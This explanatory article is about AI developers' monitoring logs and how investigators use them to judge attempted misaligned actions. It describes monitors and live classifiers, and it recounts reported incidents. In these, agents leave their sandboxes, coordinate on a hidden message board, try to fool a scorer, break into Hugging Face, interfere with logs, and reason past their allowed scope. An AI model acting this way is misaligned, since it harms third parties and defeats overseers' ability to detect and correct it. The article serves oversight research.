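# Monitoring logs as evidence of attempted misaligned actions by AI systems

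## What developers record about their AI agents

Monitoring logs are the records that AI developers keep of what their models do and write while working on a task. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now let AI systems run commands, edit files and browse the web for hours at a time without anyone watching each step, so they log the work and use software to search the logs for unauthorised actions. Much of what the software finds is ordinary error, but developers also hope to catch misaligned actions, those a system takes despite knowing they go against what its developer or user wants.

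Two episodes in the summer of 2026 brought these records to public attention. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, models undergoing an internal security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched its own records and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during similar tests. Investigators reconstructed both episodes afterwards, largely from logs.

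### Agents and transcripts

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. The model only produces text. A surrounding program finds requests written in an agreed format in that text, carries them out, and adds the results to what the model reads before it writes its next step. The requests usually run inside a sandbox, an isolated computer that limits what the agent can reach. Everything the model reads and writes passes through the surrounding program, which can save it all in order. The saved record of one run is called a transcript.

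Suppose an employee of a software company gives an agent a job. Line one of the transcript is the instruction to find out why last night's billing test failed, repair it, and leave the customer database alone. Line two is written reasoning, also called chain of thought, which is the text a model produces before or between its actions. It reads: "Test expects sample invoices, there are none. Check the settings file." Line three is a tool call, a logged request by the model to do something outside its own text, in this case to open the settings file. Line four is the result, the contents of that file, which include a password for the customer database. Line five is more reasoning: "Could use real invoices. Told to leave the database alone, but reading changes nothing." Line six is a tool call that requests two hundred invoices from the database and saves them in the test folder. Line seven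 is the result, which confirms that all two hundred arrived. Line eight is the agent's closing message to the employee: "The test passes now. It was missing sample data."

Real transcripts are far longer than invented ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses models that may work on their own for hours, days or even weeks. Most transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Real reasoning is also rougher. One agent that was missing a file during a training run thought of leaving a note for other agents and wrote, "Could communicate by uploading note 'anyone found softtrace?' but likely no."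 METR found such snippets hard to interpret without much of the surrounding text.

A tool call is only a request, so a reader has to check the result to learn what happened. In one internal run at OpenAI, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out and never ran. Someone who saw only the request would have counted damage that did not occur.

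The other feature is the model's reasoning. A reader can see from line five that the model was aware of the employee's rule when it made the database request on line six, which would otherwise look like routine work. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) makes the general point that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can work far better than monitoring its actions and final outputs alone.

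### Records outside the transcript

A transcript records what the agent requested and what it received in response. It contains much less about the systems the agent interacted with, so investigators use other records for those.

A network log lists which machine contacted which address, and when. In the tests that led to the three Claude incidents, the instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A reply from a real company's server can look much like one from a mock-up, especially because designers of security tests deliberately add realistic detail. A network log shows traffic to an outside address regardless of what the agent assumed or was told. Anthropic conceded that it and the outside firm running the tests could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

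Such logs also record the times of actions, which transcripts may lack. The transcripts METR studied gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR's investigators had to reconstruct the timing, and they checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Access logs, which track the use of passwords and keys, can be enough to prompt an investigation. A security alert about unusual use of credentials, rather than a transcript monitor, started OpenAI's investigation on 19 July. By the next day, the company had linked its own agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had made public on 16 July.

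A file snapshot is a copy of what a disk or shared store held at one moment. It can show what an agent left behind, including files whose contents never appear in full in the transcript, but not what disappeared before the snapshot was taken. In early July, for example, OpenAI staff rebuilt an internal store of software packages after heavy agent activity caused an outage. The rebuild also cleared messages that agents had been leaving for one another there, which the people handling the outage did not know about at the time.

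Messages between agents need separate study because each transcript covers a single run. To investigate the Hugging Face attack, METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, used about 1,300 transcripts and a snapshot of the rebuilt store, which agents had again turned into an improvised message board. Of the snapshot's roughly 20 million entries, about 1.2 million carried the agents' communications, mostly as fragments of files. The investigators reassembled these into more than 70,000 messages and files. By tracing messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, they could follow joint projects among roughly 1,200 agents. A single transcript would have shown one agent taking up and passing on pieces of work, but little of the larger project.

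Some records of what agents do are outside the developer's control. SiliconANGLE's news report *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes one case. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German software developers' wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade, and they rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. The day after they published their findings, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The company's own transcripts may well contain the same posts, but the researchers could read the wiki without its permission.

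### From millions of transcripts to a few cases

No developer has the staff to read everything its agents write, so a monitor, usually another AI model, reads the transcripts first and flags suspicious ones. A flag means only that a transcript needs review. In the invented example, a monitor might well flag line six, and a reviewer might then learn that the employee's team routinely lets agents read from the customer database.

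In an April 2026 report on the risks of its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic described how it monitors the agents its own staff use. Monitors built on another Claude model scan all records of some kinds of traffic and a sample of the rest. One monitor reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and a second also reads the agent's inputs. Another automated stage then removes common sources of false alarms and summarizes long transcripts to prioritize the most worrying actions. It discards 95% of the second monitor's flags. Researchers then read around 50 transcripts a week and pass on those that need more work.

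Staff still have to decide which flagged cases to investigate. Anthropic is more likely to assign a large team to a major problem than to pursue a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm. This is a sensible use of people's time, but it means staff can drop a case because it seems unimportant, without showing that the flag was wrong.

Human judgement can also fail in simpler ways. A team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July did not know that the board existed or what the communication meant. At Anthropic, monitors check training for flawed exercises that reward a model for cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed exercises in use for too long.

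Stored transcripts are especially useful because people can search them again with new questions. Anthropic logs all its training runs and most of its evaluation runs. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, it reviewed 141,006 runs of its security tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It began the review on 23 July, halted all such tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. These involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six hit the same organisation. The search looked for signs that a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed, so it could not be expected to find much else. In September the company added a fourth incident.

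After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's researchers similarly reviewed reasoning, actions and outputs from training and evaluation runs, using monitors adjusted to recognise the kinds of behaviour the attack had revealed. Based on this review, OpenAI reported that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more frequent during one training run, weeks before anyone was looking for them.

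Even in a dedicated inquiry, people may read only a small part of the evidence themselves. The investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits on AI agents that did most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators spot-checked as best they could. The investigators judged that they could not have covered the material in the time without the agents, but that relying on them left them less sure of their conclusions than they would be about a simpler incident. When a company reports that its staff "reviewed the transcripts", some of that review may have consisted of reading summaries.

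### Live monitors and later review

The monitors in Anthropic's April report analyze stored transcripts after the fact. Others run while the agent is working and can stop it.

OpenAI built a live monitor in 2026 after an internal model designed for very long tasks had repeatedly worked around restrictions. Many older safeguards evaluate one action at a time, so over a long run they can miss a series of acceptable-looking steps that leads to something the user would have refused. The new monitor checks the whole run as it develops. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often. After the Hugging Face attack, the company also committed significantly more computing power to monitoring written reasoning so that it could intervene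 sooner.

Anthropic announced changes to its monitoring on 31 August 2026. Before then, it watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic now uses a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to detect when an agent aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape it, or unexpectedly obtains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

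Anthropic modified the classifier for use in training so that training would not reward the model for evading it. A model in training learns to repeat whatever earns a good score. If being flagged lowers its score, it may learn to avoid being flagged while continuing the behaviour.

Live monitors and monitors that review transcripts afterwards leave different evidence. When a live monitor blocks an action, the transcript ends at a request that never ran, and nobody can tell from it whether the agent would have continued or changed its mind. A monitor that reviews the transcript afterwards can't prevent any of the actions in it, but it usually has a record of the complete run, including the results of each step.

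### Three questions for any log

People use monitoring logs to try to determine whether an action happened, whether it was against what people wanted, and why the model did it. Each question takes more evidence to answer than the one before.

In the invented case, lines six and seven are strong but not conclusive evidence that the agent read the customer database. The database's access log could confirm it, which is useful because a transcript can be incomplete or altered.

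It is harder to tell whether the employee objected, because "Leave the database alone" could forbid any contact or only changes. Which one it means depends more on the employee and the company's rules than on anything the agent did. This is one reason Anthropic now asks outside testers to state in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope, and to give the same information to their monitors, which otherwise can only guess which actions break the rules.

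Line five could come from a model that noticed the rule and argued its way around it, or from one that sincerely took the rule to apply only to changes. The eight lines don't show which motive the model had, so someone would have to look beyond the transcript, for instance by running the agent again with a rule that plainly forbids reading.

Anthropic identified its three incidents in about a day, but investigating why they happened took much longer. In its first published account, on 30 July, it wrote that Claude had mostly mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. A month later, it suspected motivated reasoning, in which the models may have explained away signs that the internet was real, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal. It had still not established how far the models had realised that they were acting on real systems, and was investigating this by rerunning them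 in altered environments and examining their internal states.

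## What counts as an attempted misaligned action

An agent attempts a misaligned action when it takes a real step towards something that it believes its developer or user does not want. This still counts as an attempt if the step fails or the belief is wrong. Reviewers can usually find the step in a transcript, but it is much harder to establish what the agent believed.

### Attempts

The Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2025) describes an attempt in criminal law as the incomplete form of some other offence. US federal law has no general ban on attempts and outlaws them offence by offence. Before classifying a tool call as an attempt, log reviewers should likewise be able to name what the agent was trying to do and the rule it would have broken.

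To convict someone of an attempted crime, prosecutors have to prove specific intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it, according to the Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Attempt*, a federal appeals court's guidance on instructing juries. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have drawn on, adds that the step must strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose (Open Casebook, *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*). Under older common law, courts looked at how close the person had come to finishing, but under the Code they look at what the person has already done. The commentary *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* describes this change as a significant departure. The newer approach suits logs well, because a log records the steps an agent took but often doesn't show how many remained.

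By this standard, a plan that an agent writes down but never acts on is not an attempt. Suppose the invented transcript in the previous section had ended at line five, where the agent considers using real invoices. A reviewer could say that the agent had thought of reading the customer database, but not that it had tried to. Models write down many options that they then drop. The agent that thought of leaving a note for other agents, for example, went on to write "but likely no". A written plan matters more once a step follows it, because the plan can show what the step was for. When agents work together, however, posting a plan where others will read it may itself be a substantial step, because the posting is a tool call and the others may carry the plan out.

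A failed action is an attempt if the agent had the required belief. The OpenAI model that issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop needed to do nothing more, and only a timeout prevented the damage. Failures also tend to be informative because the run continues. After reading an error message, the agent may try again, look for another route, give up or tell the user, and its response is evidence of how strongly it was pursuing the result.

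When a live monitor blocks an action before it runs, the agent has still attempted that one step. It is unclear what the agent would have done next, because that depended on a result it never received. If a monitor blocks line six of the invented transcript, the agent never sees the two hundred invoices. It might have used them and kept quiet about where they came from, as it did in the full version, or it might have noticed the customers' names, deleted the copies and told the employee.

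The uncertainty about whether a blocked step would have led to serious damage grows with the length of the plan. Suppose the damage would take five more steps. An agent with a 90% chance of taking each step after completing the one before would reach the end about 59% of the time, compared with about 3% if the chance was 50%. The log of the blocked step could look identical in both cases.

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) provides a defence for someone who freely and completely abandons an attempt. An AI agent whose task ends when a step is blocked has no chance to abandon its attempt. A reviewer can fairly report that the agent attempted the blocked step, but needs other evidence to say that it would have gone on to do damage.

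### Misaligned actions and mistakes

Whether an attempted action is misaligned depends on what the system knew. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, distinguishes misalignment, where the system knows it is violating the user's intent, from mistakes, where it causes harm without realising it.

What a company should do next depends on whether the model was confused or meant to escape oversight. The post gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors its actions. If the model was confused and was only trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that requires the user's approval for destructive commands should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it would look for a way around the filter, so the company would need stronger and more expensive protections.

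Some unwanted events in a log are malfunctions, in which part of the system fails. For instance, the surrounding program might run a command twice or garble the model's text. The agent did not choose the harmful action, so what it knew about the action is irrelevant.

Reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the designers did not want, such as copying the answers to a test instead of solving it. A model can do this knowingly or through bad judgement. In one experiment the post describes, researchers gave the model Kimi K2 Thinking practice problems and told it to write a prompt that would make another model better at mathematics in general. It often wrote the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. When the surrounding program made it note after each turn whether it risked doing this, it stopped. The researchers attributed the original behaviour to poor judgement and did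 not call it reward hacking. Others use the term for any shortcut of this kind, so a report of "reward hacking" does not by itself establish that a model knew it was cheating.

Scheming is a narrower category than misalignment. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, described scheming to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 as models knowingly deceiving humans while pursuing other goals (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). An agent that knowingly breaks a rule and says so in its closing message has taken a misaligned action without scheming.

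Hobbhahn's description covers both an agent that lies to hide a shortcut and one with a secret long-term plan, but in mid-2026 there was much more evidence of the first. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

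### What it means for a model to intend something

Words such as "knew" and "meant to" are hard to define even when applied to people. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers have developed different accounts of them, and each account would require different evidence from a log.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and desires if others can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them. He called this approach the intentional stance. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win, without knowing how its circuits work. This assumption stops being useful if the program crashes during the game. Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with the design stance, in which people predict that a thing will work as designed, and the physical stance, in which they rely on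 the laws of physics.

On Dennett's account, the billing agent wanted to get around the employee's rule if assuming that it did predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. A single transcript is poor evidence because several sets of beliefs and desires could produce the same few lines. A reviewer would need many transcripts from varied situations, including some in which the rival explanations predict different actions.

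Computer scientists have tried to define intent by what an agent would have done under other circumstances. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that people intend an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action made no difference to it. In one of their examples, Louis wants to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, so he plants a bomb at a table where Rufus will be having lunch with Sibella. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it could not affect Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it could not affect Sibella. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella, however sure he is that both will die.

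*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refined this approach for AI systems. In the simplest version of its definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

The billing agent can serve as a small worked example. Suppose it has two options, to copy the invoices or to stop and report the problem. A passing test is worth 10 points to the agent, and copying costs 1 point in effort. Copying is therefore worth 9 and stopping is worth 0, so the agent copies. To find out whether it intended the test to pass, imagine that the test will pass whatever it does:

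Value of copying: 10 − 1 = 9

Value of stopping, if the test passes anyway: 10

If the test were certain to pass, stopping would be at least as good as copying the invoices, so the agent would have no reason to copy them. The agent therefore intended the test to pass. It also intended the invoices to arrive in the test folder, because if they were certain to arrive, the test would pass without the agent doing anything. The definition thus covers the means an agent uses as well as its final goal.

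Suppose a contractor receives the test folder's contents every week, so copying the invoices also leaks customers' details. If the leak were going to happen anyway, stopping would still be worth 0, and the agent would still prefer to copy. The leak was therefore unintended, even if the agent knew about it.

In their full definition, Ward and colleagues count only the smallest sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the agent's reason to act. Without this restriction, the leak might seem to be part of what the agent intended, because stopping would again be worth 10 if both the passing test and the leak were guaranteed. Guaranteeing the passing test is enough by itself, so the leak doesn't count as intended.

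The result also depends on which alternatives the investigator considers. Suppose the agent could have made up sample invoices with 4 points of effort, leaving a value of 6. The test would pass either way, so the agent's reason for copying real invoices instead was to save 3 points of effort. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example of a man who takes one of two jobs with the same pay. He intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job. A transcript may not show which alternatives an agent considered, or whether it noticed any.

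Nobody can read scores like 9 and 10 from a real model, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test in which the investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. They illustrate it with earlier experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of a trained agent, it continued to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its usual route. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course to collect them.

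Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 advised calling for emergency help and not self-treating. Once the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin. This suggests that it gave its first answer in order to get the user to seek help.

Another of their examples is more confusing. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the text described until the added sentence named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Alternatively, it may have already known, and the explicit mention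 may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. The researchers meant to change only one outcome, but the added sentence may also have changed what the model knew or cared about.

Applying a causal definition therefore requires evidence about what the agent would have done under different conditions. The agent's written reasoning may contain clues, but a firmer answer requires rerunning the agent under those conditions.

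### The law's ladder of mental states

The third account comes from law. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* ranks mental states from purpose at the top to negligence at the bottom. The table applies these mental states to the billing agent.

| Mental state | Meaning in the Code | The billing agent | Evidence a reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person aims to do the act or cause the result | It wants to read the customer database | Signs of what the agent was after, ideally from other runs |
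| Knowledge | The person is aware of the nature of the act, or practically certain of the result | It understands that the rule forbids reading, and reads anyway | Reasoning that acknowledges the rule, or behaviour that is hard to explain otherwise |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | It suspects that the rule forbids reading, and does not ask | Signs that the agent noticed the doubt |
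| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | It never considers what the rule covers | What the agent was able to read, and a standard for what a competent agent would notice |

Negligence is the easiest to assess from a transcript because the reviewer does not have to work out what the agent was thinking. The instructions and results show what information it had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who honestly believes that a drug is harmless but has not read its warnings. They judge the doctor's blame by the probabilities that a doctor who had read the warnings would have assigned. For an AI agent, the standard is hard to set because nobody has settled how much a competent agent should notice during a long run.

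The ladder also shows that the causal definitions differ from the definition of a misaligned action. Ward and colleagues deliberately capture only direct intent, in which the agent wants the outcome. They leave out indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what it wants. On their definition, a billing agent that knowingly leaked customers' details as a by-product of passing a test would not have intended the leak. It would still have taken a misaligned action, because that requires only knowledge. Few agents are likely to want to break a rule for its own sake, so investigators who looked only for those agents would miss much of the behaviour that developers worry about.

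Open Casebook describes one form of attempt as purposely doing something that would be a crime if the circumstances were as the person believes them to be. By this definition, the billing agent attempts a misaligned action only if it requests the invoices on purpose and believes that the employee has forbidden the request, though it does not need to want to disobey.

Recklessness fits neither of the categories in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. An agent that suspects it is breaking a rule does not know that it is, but it is aware that it might be. Line five of the invented transcript, "Told to leave the database alone, but reading changes nothing," could easily be an example. Anthropic suspected another case, in which its Claude models had been reckless in pursuit of a narrow goal. Reports that sort every incident into misalignment or mistake will have to put such cases in a category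 that doesn't fit.

A court would also face a problem because criminal statutes traditionally depend on proving human intent. Liu reported that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, pointed this out around the time of the September hearing. Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of a mental state, when AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

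### Whether a model has one set of beliefs

All of this assumes that there is a fact about what "the agent" believed, but a model may not have a single coherent set of beliefs and motives. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes two ways a model could be "split-brained". It might have a belief at one point in the text and lack it at another, or one part of the network might produce an action while another registers that the action is wrong. In such a case, "it knew" might be true of only part of the system, and not the part that made the tool call. People can be inconsistent too, but investigators have far more experience with human inconsistency.

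The post responds with a version of Dennett's approach, in which motives are simple, easily described factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. Suppose a model takes more shortcuts on long tasks than on short ones, and none when someone offers to do the tedious part. Saying that the model is avoiding effort then summarises this pattern and predicts new cases, whether or not any single part of the network contains a wish to avoid effort.

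This is a good reply about motives, but a motive that explains a model's behaviour in general may not explain a particular action, just as a person known to be lazy may skip a meeting because they are ill. The reply helps less with knowledge, which can vary from one line of a transcript to the next. An investigator can still test whether a piece of information affected what the agent did. If the billing agent behaves the same with and without the employee's rule in its instructions, the claim that it read the database in spite of the rule looks weak. If it gives a vaguer account of its work only when the rule is there, that suggests it took the rule into account.

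### Mistaken permission and imagined simulations

Whether an agent attempted a misaligned action depends largely on what it believed. If the billing agent sincerely misread the employee's rule as forbidding only changes, it believed that the employee allowed it to read the invoices. Reading them was then a mistake, and may have been negligent if a competent agent would have asked, but it was not an attempted misaligned action.

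*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which DeepSeek R1 could read documentation about what would happen if it scored too well. The model often interpreted the documentation as an instruction to do badly. Someone who saw only the low scores might have concluded that it was deliberately hiding its abilities.

The opposite error, dismissing a real attempt, is easier to overlook. Suppose the employee's team allows agents to read from the database, but the agent thinks the rule forbids it and reads anyway. The reviewer checks the team's policy, sees that reading is allowed and dismisses the flag as a false alarm. But this was an attempt under the Model Penal Code's test, which is based on the circumstances as the person believes them to be. It should also worry a safety team more than the honest misreading, because the agent was willing to break what it believed was a rule.

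An agent that breaks into a real company's server while convinced that the server is a mock-up has not attempted to break into a real company. Anthropic's first explanation of most of the Claude incidents was similar. According to the post, researchers who studied Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found that it often treated test environments as puzzles that called for unconventional solutions, or as simulations without consequences in which it should play along. Even a sincere mistake of this kind calls for a remedy, because the company that owns the server suffers the same intrusion.

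Believing that nothing is real does not excuse everything an agent does, however. An exercise can have its own rules, such as a list of machines that are out of bounds, and an agent can knowingly break them whether or not it thinks the machines are real. An agent that thinks there is a 30% chance that a server is real, and attacks it anyway, has also accepted a substantial risk of attacking a real company, which is closer to recklessness than to an innocent mistake.

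Agents can also mistake a simulation for the real world. An agent that tries to disable a safeguard it believes is real has attempted a misaligned action, even if the safeguard is fake and disabling it could do no harm. Safety testers rely on this when they build realistic test environments. If the agent realizes it is being tested, its action is much weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test.

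### How METR grades incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is an online catalogue of real incidents in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. It scores the incidents on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox, getting around safeguards or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal what it had done, such as lying to users, discouraging them from looking into false statements or erasing evidence.

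Each scale has four tiers, based on the level of oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behaviour within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers resisting an active human investigation or an effort to shut the agent down. Subverting routine security or monitoring falls between them. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, then ranks the incidents within each tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

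The billing agent would probably score low on both scales. It went beyond its instructions only by reading data. It may have left out the source of the invoices to conceal it or just to be brief, and the employee could have found the source by opening the test folder.

METR's catalogue contained 44 incidents as of June 2026, and METR adds cases as it finds them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the same figure shortly after OpenAI disclosed the July attack. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved elements of both overreach and deception. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

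METR picked 18 of the incidents from its own evaluations. It quickly reviewed the cheating it had found, which included more than 100 solutions, and chose the most interesting cases. Another 21 incidents came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and 3 came from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the remaining 2 anonymously. METR left out evaluations designed to provoke misaligned behaviour.

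METR's scales usefully separate what an agent did from how it tried to hide it. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, uses five warning levels. Its warning signs include acquiring resources without authorisation, which a log may show directly. They also include goal misgeneralisation, in which a model carries a goal it learned in training into situations where that goal is wrong. This is an explanation of behaviour, so a reviewer would have to test it before counting it as a sign.

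METR's grades also require a judgment about what the agent knew. An incident enters the catalogue only if METR judges that the agent deliberately acted against the user's intentions, and the overreach scale measures how far it "knowingly" went. METR acknowledges that incidents are harder to grade and interpret because public accounts often contain very limited information. When an account describes an agent's actions in a sentence or two and includes nothing about its reasoning, the overreach grade depends partly on an assumption about what the agent knew.

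METR also stated that none of the agents in its catalogue had taken effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence in transcripts or other logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR made that statement before the events of July 2026. According to Liu, METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators in September that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, including by trying to interfere with logs.

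## Whether the record is complete and true

Before reviewers use a log to judge what an agent knew, they need to establish that it covers the events in question, that nobody with an interest in the outcome could have changed it, and that whoever reads it interprets it correctly. If the invented billing transcript were missing line five, for instance, a reviewer would probably attribute the database request to carelessness.

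### Custody and coverage

Police and courts deal with a similar problem through the chain of custody, a written account of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. With digital evidence, an examiner normally copies the whole disk and works only on the copy. The examiner also computes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the contents. Changing even one character of the data gives a different hash, so anyone can repeat the calculation later to check that the copy hasn't changed.

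A hash can't show that the data was accurate when the examiner copied it. If a suspect edits a file on Monday and the police copy the disk on Tuesday, the hash will match the edited version. Some organisations guard against this by sending each log entry, as soon as it is created, to a separate machine where users can add entries but not change old ones.

AI logs are harder to protect than most. The developer records, stores and searches them and decides who else may see them, and their contents may embarrass the developer. The agent under suspicion may also spend days working inside the developer's own systems. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes an October 2026 post arguing that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It also includes reports on two three-week exercises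 in which outside researchers attacked a developer's internal monitoring, one at Anthropic (reported in March) and one at OpenAI (reported in October). Both teams found new vulnerabilities.

Coverage depends on how widely a company searches as well as on what it stores. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its July review of 141,006 test runs, and the fourth Claude incident, which took place in January, came to light only in August. Anthropic could not have counted that incident for about seven months.

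### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack is the best test so far of whether outsiders can use AI logs to establish what happened. It began with ExploitGym, an exercise in which each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent had instructions to use one particular weakness in the program, with a warning that any other approach would fail. On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough budget to run for days. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, so many agents had tasks they could not complete honestly.

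OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that named itself PHASEONE10841 decided that its task was impossible and left a request for help in a shared store of software packages. Others soon found the message and replied. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." Within six hours, 76 agents had posted almost 2,000 messages.

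The agents worked out within a few hours how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the target. They could have submitted these flags and received perfect scores. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. They spent most of the following days trying to fool this scorer, although, as METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

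The agents coordinated on a large scale. An agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841, but a much bigger budget, took over its notes and began assigning work to others. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with it. Some agents agreed to end their own runs, or to risk failing their tasks, to gather information for the rest. One of them still had a very large budget when others urged it to give up its run. It had already seen its flag and expected to fail, so it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

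The agents became interested in Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by about 16:00 UTC another agent could run its own commands there. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before it began.

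Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

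Hugging Face made that count from its own investigation, so OpenAI is not the only source of evidence that the attack took place. The transcripts also support Hugging Face's statement that it cut off access on 13 July. But evidence about the agents' reasoning comes only from OpenAI's transcripts and the message board.

### What the investigators concluded about motive

After reading the agents' reasoning, METR concluded that most of them were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Early news coverage had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test.

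This conclusion is based on the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. AI models read the transcripts and tagged every reason each agent expressed for joining. They found that 97 agents expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or other agents' records, 66 in wider access to infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. When the models had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

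The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they thought the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent looking for records of earlier runs might want an answer to copy, or it might want to see how the scorer had treated other answers. The evidence for which motive was more common is therefore weaker than the evidence that both were common. Still, the circumstances make the scorer explanation more plausible, because many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, and the board already had a way to produce the flags.

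There is stronger evidence that the agents knew they were going beyond their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for this awareness and found it often. They saw no agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the exercise. This makes the attack much closer to a misaligned action than to a mistake, at least for the agents that spelled out their reasoning.

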